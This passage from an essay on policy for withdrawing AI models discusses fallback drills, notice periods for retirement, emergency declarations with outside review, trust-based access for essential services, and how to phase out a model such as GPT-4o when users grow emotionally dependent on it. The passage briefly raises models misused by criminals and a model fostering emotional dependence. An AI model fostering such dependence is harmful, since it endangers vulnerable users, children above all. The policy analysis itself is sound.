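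A developer can only find out whether a fallback works by practising with it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority, in favour of constantly testing its safeguards against attack. Those tests can show whether a criminal could get past a filter, but not whether support staff could cope if a popular model were withdrawn. A developer could ask volunteers to use the fallback for a week and see what problems arose.

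Separate rules for emergencies would also help. OpenAI already reserves the right to give developers less notice for safety reasons, while ChatGPT subscribers have only had Altman's promise of "plenty of notice". A clearer policy could guarantee subscribers a fixed period, such as 90 days, before an ordinary retirement, allow withdrawal without notice in an emergency, and name the people who can declare one. Users would have more reason to believe a declaration if the company rarely made one and an outside reviewer had to confirm it within a few days. Without outside review, executives might be tempted to call an unpopular product decision an emergency.

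Restricting a model for only some users could keep the most important services running. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company restricts a model that criminals are misusing but exempts emergency services and energy firms. OpenAI's framework includes a similar idea, called trust-based access. This fails if attackers can break into the trusted accounts, which is why the fictional company in a third scenario shuts out everyone.

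It is harder to decide which users should lose access to a model when the danger is emotional dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI limited GPT-4o to paying users, but whether people could pay had little to do with whether they were at risk. Letting long-standing users keep the model while closing it to new ones would spare many people a sudden loss and prevent new attachments. It would also leave the model with the people who had used it most, some of whom may have been in the greatest danger from it. A developer could at least start by withdrawing the model from children, who have the strongest claim to protection, and new users, who have the least to lose, and give everyone else more time.
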